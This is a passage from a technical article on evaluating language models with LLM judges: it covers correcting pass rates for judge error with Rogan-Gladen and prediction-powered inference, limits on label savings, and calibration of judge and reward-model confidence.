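Mixing strong and weak judges reduced the correlation. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number on RewardBench, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, while the three frontier judges from different companies reached 93.3% on their own. On 300 safety pairs, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%. The effective number describes how independent the mistakes are, and a panel can have more independent mistakes simply because it makes more mistakes.

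Shared errors also affect significance tests. If ten judges each compare 100 pairs of answers, there are 1,000 votes but only 100 pairs. In resampled tests on one part of RewardBench, treating the votes as independent gave a significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% when treating each pair as one observation. The extra significant results weren't necessarily wrong, since one set of answers was better according to the labels, but the votes didn't justify that much confidence. Averaging the votes on each pair before running the test fixes this problem.

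### Errors that agreement can't reveal

Without human labels, a developer can still see when judges disagree, and may be tempted to treat agreement as the goal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, trained a small neural network to make judges agree more by adjusting their Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into one number per player. Ten models judged one another's answers, and the network learned to change the size and outcome of each rating update so that every judge's ratings moved towards the average of all ten. The network also received a measure of how closely each answer resembled the judge's own, which helps it correct for self-preference.

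On 100 new prompts with human labels, the standard deviation of ratings between judges fell from 194 to 71, and the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Removing the information about the judge's own answer reduced the standard deviation further, to 66, but lowered the correlation to 0.51, which was below its level before any correction, so a developer who looked only at agreement between judges would have chosen the version that matched human ratings less well.

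The plain average of the ten judges' original ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings, higher than that of any single corrected judge. The network may be worth using when running all ten judges is too expensive. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, though, that training judges towards the average can reinforce a bias that most of them share.

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), a medical study in Rwanda, found an error that all the LLM judges shared. It collected answers by language models and clinicians to questions from community health workers. Six other Rwandan clinicians and five LLM judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, rated about 3,000 answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. The LLM judges were very consistent between runs, with an average κ of 0.90 for the same judge. Pairs of LLM judges agreed more (0.53)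 than pairs of clinicians (0.32), but an LLM judge and a clinician agreed least (0.22).

The researchers counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude met this standard on four of the 11 criteria, the most of any judge. A jury that gave all five judges equal weight met it on only one, and a jury with weights chosen to match the clinicians' scores met it on five. Where the juries missed the standard, they were sometimes too lenient and sometimes too harsh. The researchers appear to have chosen the weights and tested the weighted jury on the same scores, so it could do worse on new answers.

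Averaging helped when the evaluation moved from English to Kinyarwanda. MedGemma, a medical model, became more lenient, and GPT-5 became harsher. These opposite shifts could cancel in the average, and the equal-weight jury's distance from the clinicians' scores hardly changed.

When scoring answers for potential demographic bias, virtually every LLM judge gave every answer a perfect five, while the clinicians marked some answers down. Combining the judges' scores in a jury could not correct this, because any weighted average of fives is five. Repeating the calls or measuring the agreement between judges would also have suggested that nothing was wrong. The researchers had only the clinicians' scores to indicate that the judges were missing something. Those scores are open to question too, because they came from pairs of raters who discussed their differences, and the clinicians tended to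 favour answers written by other clinicians.

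## Estimating a true pass rate from an imperfect judge

A developer can use human scores, like those of the Rwandan clinicians, to correct a judge's pass rate on thousands of outputs. People label only a small sample, and the developer compares their labels with the judge's verdicts on the same outputs. The comparison gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of incorrect answers it fails. The developer uses both to adjust the pass rate.

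### Reversing the judge's errors

Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge rightly passes θq₁ of all the answers and wrongly passes (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) of them. Its raw pass rate is the sum:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

Take the judge from earlier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. A model that got everything wrong would have a raw pass rate of 30%, and one that got everything right would have 90%. Solving the equation for θ recovers the true rate:

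θ̂ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimate in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to LLM judges. If this judge passes 60% of a model's answers, the corrected rate is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6, or 50%.

All three inputs are themselves estimates. The raw rate comes from n test outputs, the specificity from m₀ labelled incorrect answers, and the sensitivity from m₁ labelled correct ones. The variance of the corrected rate has a term for each:

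variance of θ̂ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ̂)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ̂² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

With 1,000 test outputs and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the three terms in the numerator are 0.00024, 0.000525 and 0.000225. Dividing their sum by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.00275, or a standard error of 5.2 points. The corrected rate is therefore 50% ± 10 points at 95% confidence. A developer who treated the judge's verdicts as exact would report 60% ± 3 points, an interval that excludes the true rate. If the judge graded 100,000 outputs, the naive interval would shrink to ±0.3 points but still be centred on 60%. The corrected interval would shrink only to ±9 points, because most of its uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

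For small labelled samples, the paper adds one success and one failure to each count, so that a judge that gets 10 out of 10 right doesn't count as perfect. In 10,000 simulated evaluations with the error rates above, its intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. The naive intervals almost never did, except at a few true rates. The paper also tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The corrected intervals for six models contained the win rate from human votes in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

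The denominator of the correction, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is Youden's J, the judge's pass rate on correct answers minus its pass rate on incorrect ones. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes both kinds equally often, and the standard error grows in proportion to 1/J. If a judge is right 55% of the time on both kinds of answer, about 110 labels are enough, by the paper's approximation, for the corrected rate to have less bias than the raw one. But if half the answers are correct, the corrected rate will have a standard error of about 47 points, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

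The formula can also return impossible values. In the running example, any raw rate below 30% gives a negative share of correct answers. Such values may come from sampling error, especially when the outcome being counted is rare, as safety violations often are. They may also mean that the judge's error rates have changed.

The same approach works for more than two grades if the developer estimates how often the judge gives each grade for each true grade. The paper simulated a judge that overused the middle of a six-grade scale for reviewing conference papers. The judge gave 312 of 1,000 items a "weak accept" when the true number was 250. The correction lowered the estimate to 265, but it made standard errors two to five times as large, depending on the grade. Each grade also needs its own labelled examples, which may be hard to collect for grades that people rarely give.

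### Dividing the labelling budget

In the variance formula, the uncertainty about specificity has a weight of (1 − θ̂)² and the uncertainty about sensitivity has a weight of θ̂². If most answers are correct, labels on correct answers therefore do more to narrow the interval. For judges with error rates near zero, the best division is approximately:

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁))

The developer doesn't know the error rates in advance, so the paper suggests first labelling about ten answers of each kind to estimate them, then using the formula to split the remaining labels. With a raw rate of 60%, the formula assigns 107 of 200 labels to incorrect answers and 93 to correct ones, which gives almost the same interval as an equal split. The split matters more when the model is good. If 90% of the answers are correct, this judge's raw pass rate is 84%, and the formula assigns 50 labels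 to incorrect answers and 150 to correct ones. This gives an interval of ±8.4 points, compared with ±9.7 for an equal split. Minimising the variance exactly would give a split of 29 and 171 and an interval of ±8.2, so the formula's approximation widens the interval by only about 0.2 points on each side.

People have to label answers to find the incorrect ones, so if 10% are incorrect, finding 50 takes about 500 labels. Searching only the answers that the judge failed would be quicker, but every incorrect answer found there is one that the judge correctly failed, so the estimated specificity would be too high. To correct for this, a developer has to sample passed answers as well and weight each label by the inverse of that answer's probability of being sampled. Another option is to plant errors in correct answers, though planted errors may be easier or harder for the judge to detect than real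 ones.

### Prediction-powered inference

If the 200 labelled answers are a random sample of the outputs that the developer wants to grade, the simplest estimate is the share that people marked correct, which doesn't require the judge. At a true rate of 50%, its interval is ±6.9 points. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives a wider interval of ±10.3 points, even though it uses the same 200 labels plus 1,000 verdicts from the judge. It does worse because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and does not use the share of labelled answers that were correct.

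*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives when the correction beats human labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of judge verdicts. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must be above about 85%. Even at 90%, the correction helps only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges that the paper tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier set, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

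Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, described a method that uses the labels both ways. For a pass rate, it works as follows:

1. Run the judge on a large number N of unlabelled outputs, count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and take the average.
2. Draw another n outputs at random from the same source, and have both people and the judge grade them.
3. On each of these, subtract the human label from the judge's verdict. The average difference is the judge's measured bias, which the paper calls the rectifier.
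4. Subtract the rectifier from the average in step 1.
5. Add an interval of ±1.96 × √(σ²_d/n + σ²_f/N), where σ²_d is the variance of the differences in step 3 and σ²_f is the variance of the judge's verdicts.

In the running example, the judge wrongly passes 30 of the 200 labelled answers and wrongly fails 10. The rectifier is (30 − 10)/200, or 10 points, and subtracting it lowers the raw pass rate from 60% to 50%. The method makes no assumption about how the judge reaches its verdicts, because the random sample measures the judge's average error directly. It is more precise when the judge is usually right, since most of the differences between verdicts and labels are then zero, and the differences vary less than the labels do. Here the differences have a variance of 0.19 and the labels 0.25, so the interval is ±6.8 points, hardly narrower than the interval from the labels alone.

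With a better model, it's worse than ignoring the judge. If 90% of the answers are correct, the differences have a variance of 0.116 and the labels only 0.09. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing how much weight to give the judge. For a pass rate, the estimate becomes:

θ̂ = human pass rate on labelled outputs + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled outputs − judge's pass rate on labelled outputs)

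If the judge passes more of the unlabelled outputs than of the labelled ones, the labelled outputs are probably slightly worse than average, and the estimate should move up. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The variance is lowest when λ equals the covariance between labels and verdicts, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the verdicts. In the example, this value of λ is 0.52.

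The table compares the methods for the same judge, with 200 randomly chosen labels and 1,000 unlabelled outputs:

| Method | True rate 50% | True rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 60 ± 3.0 | 84 ± 2.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 50 ± 10.3 | 90 ± 8.3 |
| Human labels only | 50 ± 6.9 | 90 ± 4.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50 ± 6.8 | 90 ± 5.2 |
| The same with the best λ | 50 ± 5.7 | 90 ± 3.7 |

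A developer who can label a random sample of the outputs in question should therefore use the last method. In practice λ has to be estimated too, so real intervals will be slightly less favourable than these.

### How many labels a judge can save

Even the best of these methods reduces the interval only from ±6.9 to ±5.7 in the example, and more verdicts from the judge would hardly help. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this limit applies to every unbiased method that combines a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts with a random sample of human labels. Let ρ be the correlation between the verdicts and the labels. The judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most:

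1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example with a true rate of 50%, ρ² is 0.375. However many outputs the judge grades, combining its grades with the 200 labels therefore gives an estimate at most as precise as one from 320 labels alone.

Their main result is that a judge no better than the model it grades can at most double the effective number of labels. If the judge's verdicts match the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are correct, then ρ² cannot exceed one half. An evaluation that needs 1,000 human labels without the judge would still need at least 500 with it.

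The rate at which a judge agrees with people doesn't show how many human labels it can save. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly and a judge's verdicts are right 95% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers, the model gets 50 wrong and the judge makes 50 mistakes. In the best case, the judge rejects all 50 wrong answers, and its mistakes are all rejections of correct ones. Half of its 100 rejections are then false, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels (ρ²) is 0.47, and each label is as useful as 1.9 labels without the judge. In the worst case, the judge's 50 mistakes are all passes of wrong answers, so it passes everything and its verdicts add nothing to the labels.

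Dorner and colleagues also measured the correlation on real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, they marked models' answers against the judge's own answers, and on MT-Bench they used GPT-4's verdicts. The possible gain was below a factor of two, and often far below, except when strong judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its pass-or-fail verdicts helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, the factor rose slightly above two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate.

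These models are old, but the theorem holds for any model, provided that judging is about as hard as answering. If a judge has a reference answer, or the task is easier to check than to do, the judge may make far fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes a fraction ε as many, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge that makes a tenth as many could in principle multiply the effective number of labels by up to 20. Stratified sampling, in which people label a set number of outputs from each of several groups, can also slightly exceed the theorem's limit, but in the paper's tests it rarely more than doubled the effective number of labels either.

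### When error rates differ between models

Since a judge saves so few labels on any one model, developers will want to reuse labels from one model to the next. They can't do this with prediction-powered inference, because its rectifier is the judge's average error on one set of outputs. Suppose 75% of the old model's answers were correct. The running example's judge wrongly passes 7.5% of the old model's answers and wrongly fails another 7.5%, so the rectifier is zero. If only 50% of the new model's answers are correct, the judge passes 60% of them, and reusing the old rectifier leaves the estimate at 60%.

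The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the right answer of 50% in this case. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* presents this robustness to distribution shift as a main advantage. In its simulations, the true rate in the test set was fixed at 50%, and the corrected rate remained unbiased as the share of correct answers in the labelled sample moved from 25% to 75%. But the simulations also kept the judge's sensitivity and specificity fixed, and those of real judges may vary.

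Suppose models A and B are both 60% correct, and the judge passes 90% of the correct answers from either model. B's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge fails 90% of A's wrong answers but only 70% of B's. If the developer pools the labelled answers from both models, the estimated specificity is 80%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
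| Specificity | 90% | 70% |
| Raw pass rate | 58% | 66% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 60% | 60% |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 54% | 66% |

The pooled correction widens a false gap from 8 points to 11. With 1,000 outputs from each model and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the interval around that gap is about ±6 points, so B's lead would look statistically significant, and more data would make it look more significant.

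The correction widens the gap because, when two models share the same error rates, the 1 − q₀ terms cancel and only a division remains:

corrected gap = raw gap / J

Applying one set of error rates to every model divides the gaps between their raw scores by the same number between 0 and 1. This widens the gaps but leaves the ranking unchanged, unless corrected scores reach 0% or 100%, so the correction can't fix a ranking the judge got wrong.

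Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such errors in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges saw each model's reasoning with the final choice removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The questions have an answer key, so the true accuracies are known. Fiedler used a random third of the questions as the labelled sample and took the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers only, as a developer might do after labelling an older model and then wanting to test a newer one. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

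| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates, twice the labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as with shared rates | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

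In biology, Gemma's true pass rate was 5 points higher than Qwen's, but the shared correction put it 33 points lower. The main cause was a difference in sensitivity, since Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, so the interval was too wide to be useful.

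PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in biology but overstated its lead, probably because of bad luck in the random split. When a judge is this weak, PPI++ gives it little weight and mostly returns the average of the human labels, and the labelled third seems to have contained more questions that suited Gemma.

The judges in this test could not see the final answer, and a judge that rightly rejected flawed reasoning would count as mistaken if the model had still reached the right choice. Judges that see whole answers may have lower and more stable error rates, but a developer can't assume that they do. Raw scores were also inaccurate in maths, where the judge performed much better.

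Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each model and reporting the difference, ΔJ. If the interval for ΔJ excludes zero, the developer shouldn't share error rates between the models. An interval that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing them. In the maths results, the interval ran from −0.25 to +0.02, which includes zero but also allows a large difference.

A more basic problem is that J adds sensitivity and specificity together, so ΔJ can miss a judge that is more lenient with one model. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one model, and 0.7 and 0.9 on the other. J is 0.6 for both, so ΔJ is zero. But if both models are 60% correct, applying the first model's error rates to the second gives it a corrected rate of 27%. Something similar happened with Fiedler's engineering questions. Mistral Large failed 80% of Qwen's wrong answers and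 64% of Gemma's, but it was slightly more likely to pass Gemma's right ones, and the interval for ΔJ included zero. Gemma's true lead was 1.2 points, but the shared correction increased it to 20.8. The interval for the difference in specificity, −0.25 to −0.07, excluded zero and would have clearly revealed the problem. It is therefore better to compare sensitivity and specificity separately between models.

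The two papers are compatible because the guarantee in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* covers a change in how many answers are correct, while Fiedler's failures come from a change in how often the judge misjudges them. Switching to a new model usually changes both. The first paper justifies its assumption by noting that developers use the same judge and prompt on both sets of outputs, but Mistral Large also judged Gemma and Qwen with the same prompt. The first paper names length, style and type of prompt as factors that could break the assumption, and suggests estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long answers and then combining the groups. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and allows them to vary between groups of outputs. Grouping helps only if the groups capture whatever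 makes the judge treat the models differently.

Old labels can still be a rough guide, but to check whether the judge's error rates carry over to a new model, the developer needs labels on that model's outputs. If those outputs are a random sample, PPI++ will usually make better use of the new labels than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

### When people disagree about the right label

All of these methods take the human label as correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies "indeterminate" tasks, where more than one label is reasonable. For example, whether a comment is toxic can depend on the cultural context. To choose a judge, people usually make each rater choose one option, combine the choices into a single label for each item, and pick the judge that agrees with those labels most often.

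This can select the wrong judge. In an invented example, 60 of 100 comments are clear and 40 could reasonably be called either toxic or not. When the raters have to choose, they call all 40 toxic. Judge A labels every clear comment correctly and calls the other 40 not toxic, so it agrees with the raters 60% of the time. Judge B calls the 40 toxic, as the raters do, but gets 10 of the clear comments wrong, so it agrees 90% of the time. Someone choosing by agreement rate would pick Judge B, although only Judge B made real mistakes.

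Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to mark every option they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option for cases where both yes and no are reasonable. In a test on one dataset, where five commercial models rated the toxicity of online comments, the usual methods chose a judge that did 34% worse than the one chosen when the researchers allowed for several reasonable labels. Existing collections of ratings mostly contain forced choices. To reinterpret them, researchers have to know how raters choose between two options that both seem reasonable, which the ratings alone don't show.

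The same problem affects what a corrected pass rate means. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are clearly toxic, 70% are clearly not, and 20% could be called either. The toxicity rate is 10% if only the clear cases count and 30% if every arguable case does. If raters call half of the arguable cases toxic, prediction-powered inference will converge on 20%, and more labels will narrow the interval around that figure. The developer first has to decide what counts as toxic, for instance any output for which at least half of the raters would accept that label.

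### What can be inferred without human labels

Without labels, a developer can still use the raw score to bound the true pass rate by guessing ranges for the judge's error rates. If a judge passes 60% of the answers, and its sensitivity is between 80% and 100% and its specificity between 60% and 90%, the true rate is between 33% and 71%. This range is wide, and it may miss the true rate if the guesses are wrong.

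A judge's bias cancels out of a ranking only if it is the same for every model, and it may not be. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with people on a share r of a model's outputs, its score for that model can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. A judge that overrates one model and underrates another can therefore reverse any true gap smaller than twice that amount, which is 30 points at 85% agreement. To guarantee the right order for two models that are 2 points apart, agreement would have to be above 99% for both. This is the worst case, and most judges will do better.

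The worst case can arise naturally when a judge is weaker than the models it grades. Suppose a judge answers 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the judge's answers serve as the key, A matches the judge on the 80 questions they both got right and the 15 they both got wrong, for a score of 95. B matches on 80 and 5, for a score of 85. The ranking is reversed because the judge marks a model down for every question that the model gets right and the judge gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when every model gets right everything that the judge gets right. Real models don't fully meet that condition, and when Llama 3 70B supplied the key for ten top models on MMLU, the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

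Some methods try to remove a known bias from a ranking without checking the result against human judgments. For example, a developer might assume that any effect of length on the judge's choices is a bias, and subtract it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this on several sets of answers. The subtraction helped on LLMBar, where length has no real connection with quality. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, length had a correlation of 0.79 with human quality scores, and removing its effect made it harder to find the best summaries. On Nectar, which has seven answers per question, the share of the top two answers that the method recovered fell from 0.58 to 0.52. Nectar's reference ranking comes from GPT-4, which may also favor longer answers, so that result can't show whether people would have preferred them.

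To find out whether a judge's preference for long answers is a bias, the developer needs human labels on some short and some long answers.

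## How far an evaluator's stated confidence can be trusted

An evaluator's confidence could help developers reserve expensive human labels for the verdicts most likely to be wrong. An LLM judge can report that it is 90% sure, and a reward model's scores imply a probability that people will prefer one answer to another. These numbers are calibrated if, for example, verdicts given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. LLM judges have often been overconfident, and a reward model's probability leaves out one kind of doubt.

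### Lack of knowledge and genuine disagreement

An evaluator may be unsure because it has seen too few similar cases. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it. An evaluator may also be unsure because people disagree about the case or because the question itself involves randomness, which is aleatoric uncertainty. If half of all readers prefer a formal letter and half prefer a friendly one, collecting more votes will leave the split at 50%.

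*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure uncertainty in reward models, gives the usual formula for separating the two. Let Y be 1 if a person prefers answer A to answer B. Imagine all the models that fit the training data reasonably well, and write p for the probability that one of them gives to Y = 1. Then:

variance of Y = variance of p across models + average of p(1 − p)

The variance across models of p, the probability each model gives A, is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and the average of p(1 − p) is the aleatoric part. If every model gives A a 50% chance, the total is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If half the models give A a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, the average and the total are still 50% and 0.25, but 0.16 of the total is now epistemic. More labels would help settle which models are right in the second case, but would change almost nothing in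 the first.

### Getting a confidence from an LLM judge

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to get a confidence estimate for a judge's verdict. The simplest is to ask the judge for a percentage along with the verdict.

Another source is the judge's token probabilities. A language model writes by giving a score, called a logit, to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). When the judge is about to write "A" or "B", the developer can read the logits l_A and l_B and convert them:

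p(A) = exp(l_A) / (exp(l_A) + exp(l_B))

The confidence is the larger of p(A) and p(B). The developer can also measure confidence by calling the judge ten times with some randomness and counting how often the judge gives its most common verdict. If the judge chooses A in eight of the ten calls, the confidence is 80%.

Neither calculation directly measures whether the verdict is right. Repeated calls measure variance, so a judge with a strong bias and little variance will get a confidence close to 100%. Token probabilities measure how likely the next word is, given what the judge has already written. After a paragraph arguing for A, the word "A" is very likely to follow, even if the argument is bad.

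This may be why *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found token probabilities above 0.999 when judges returned their verdicts in a structured format. On three Qwen3.5 judges, the probabilities were higher on wrong verdicts. The chance that a right verdict had a higher probability than a wrong one (the AUROC) was 32–49%, where guessing would give 50%. Qi and colleagues instead calculated confidence from the judge's written reasoning, for example by checking whether its individual findings supported the final verdict. This raised the AUROC to 56–70%, which is still modest.

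Token probabilities are also becoming harder to get. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models have never returned them and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers who run an open model themselves can also use a linear probe, a small classifier that estimates confidence from the judge's internal activations. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) explores this method.

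### Measuring calibration

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts with 90% confidence, of which 75 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the bins' sizes:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

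= (100/200) × |0.75 − 0.90| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.075

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

= [75 × 0.1² + 25 × 0.9² + 60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6²] / 200 = 0.225

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score, but they measure different things. If the judge had reported 75% confidence instead of 90%, its ECE would be zero, but its Brier score would fall only to 0.214. The remaining 0.214 is there because the judge's confidence scores don't separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones within each group.

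ECE depends on the choice of bins. Consider a judge that gives half its verdicts 90% confidence and is right on 80% of them, and gives the other half 60% confidence and is right on 70%. Its ECE is 0.10 with one bin for each confidence level, but zero with a single bin, because the errors cancel. A judge can also get a perfect ECE by giving every verdict the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, but this doesn't help in deciding which verdicts to check. In the running example, a constant confidence of 67.5% would have a Brier score of 0.219, slightly better than the judge's. AUROC is therefore worth reporting too, since a constant confidence gets only 50% on it.

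### How overconfident judges are

Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench, where one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The table shows six of the models, with ECE in percentage points. Accuracy covers only verdicts with a stated confidence.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, ten calls | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
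| OpenAI o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 | 18.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 47.4 | 54.3 | 53.5 |

Repeating the call made the overconfidence worse for most of these judges. GPT-4o's majority verdict was right on 49.7% of pairs and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 47.1 points, which implies that its calls agreed with one another about 97% of the time.

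The figures for the weakest judges need some caution. Mistral-Nemo was right only 20% of the time, although guessing would give 50%. The wrong answers in JudgeBench may be especially likely to mislead weak judges, or the scoring may have counted something other than a wrong choice as a mistake, which would make the calibration errors too high as well.

Tian and colleagues also tried giving one model the verdicts and explanations of the other judges. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy was 86.3% and ECE was 6.4 points, compared with 80.0% and 10.8 for a majority vote. The choice of model matters a great deal, since GPT-4o in the same role overruled the majority correctly 6 times and incorrectly 112 times.

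Prompting seems to help newer judges state their confidence more accurately. Hsiao tested up to 18 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with two additions to the usual request for a confidence: a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past, and an instruction to argue for both verdicts before choosing. On tests of whether a text is faithful to its source, these additions cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9 to 3.8 points. Older models lost accuracy with the longer prompt, while newer ones mostly kept theirs.

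Hsiao concludes that stated confidence is now a better signal than token probabilities, which reverses the usual advice. The evidence is limited, because the comparison covers only four GPT models and doesn't measure calibration. It measures how well scores follow experts' ratings of summaries, particularly on qualities the experts disagreed about. Some of the advantage may also come from the richer prompt. But when a company doesn't return token probabilities, the developer has to use another signal anyway.

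Recent models aren't all overconfident, at least when they answer questions themselves. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question and had a Brier score of 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, much worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence. Five of the 15 models did worse than that baseline, so a recent model isn't necessarily well calibrated. Calibration may also differ when models judge answers, because the prompt can already contain a persuasive wrong answer.

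### Corrections that fail on a new task

With enough labels, a developer can correct an overconfident judge. Temperature scaling converts each confidence to log-odds and divides by a constant. In the running example, dividing by 2 turns 90% into 75%, which is right, but it also turns 60% into 55%, which is too low. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, so it can fit both groups. If the multiplier is positive, neither method changes how the verdicts rank by confidence, so a judge whose confidence is higher on its mistakes will keep that problem.

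A correction to an evaluator's stated confidence that works on one task may do harm on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitted corrections on one of eight tasks, such as mathematics or summarisation, and applied them to the others, in 1,176 transfers. By their measure, Platt scaling fitted on the old task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for temperature scaling with only 16 labels from the new task. Part of that gap may come from the difference in method. The test sets had only 24 items each, and all but one of the 13 judges were small models.

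Their theoretical result, which doesn't depend on the sample, is that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from that task or an assumption about how it differs from the old one. Suppose a judge reports 80% confidence for every output on a new task. No one can tell from the outputs and confidences alone whether all the verdicts are right or only half. Any single corrected figure will be at least 25 points off in one of the two cases.

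### What a single reward score leaves out

A Bradley-Terry reward model produces probabilities, such as a 73% chance that people will prefer an answer with a 1-point lead. The remaining 27% is aleatoric uncertainty. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that the scores are wrong. A reward model trained only on English chat will still score two Ukrainian legal contracts, and it could put one ahead by the same 1 point as it would after seeing thousands of similar contracts. As *RewardUQ* points out, all the uncertainty about the score itself is epistemic under this formula, and a single number can't express it.

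Some reward models predict a mean and a variance for each answer. The variance alone captures only aleatoric uncertainty, which is the noise in the reward. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) therefore trains several such models and also measures the largest difference between any two of them.

### Ensembles of heads

The most direct way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) fine-tuned every model in its ensemble in full, giving each a different random final layer and a random half of the training examples at double weight. The models should give similar scores where the data determine the score, while their different starting points and samples keep their scores apart elsewhere.

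Training and storing many complete networks takes a lot of computing power and storage, so developers often add several small heads to one shared base, as Banerjee and colleagues did. The base turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each head turns the embedding into a score. Sharing the base cut the storage for their ten reward models from about 90 gigabytes to 9.34 gigabytes.

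With K heads, the ensemble's score r is the average of the heads' scores, and its uncertainty u is their standard deviation. A developer can then put an interval around each answer's score:

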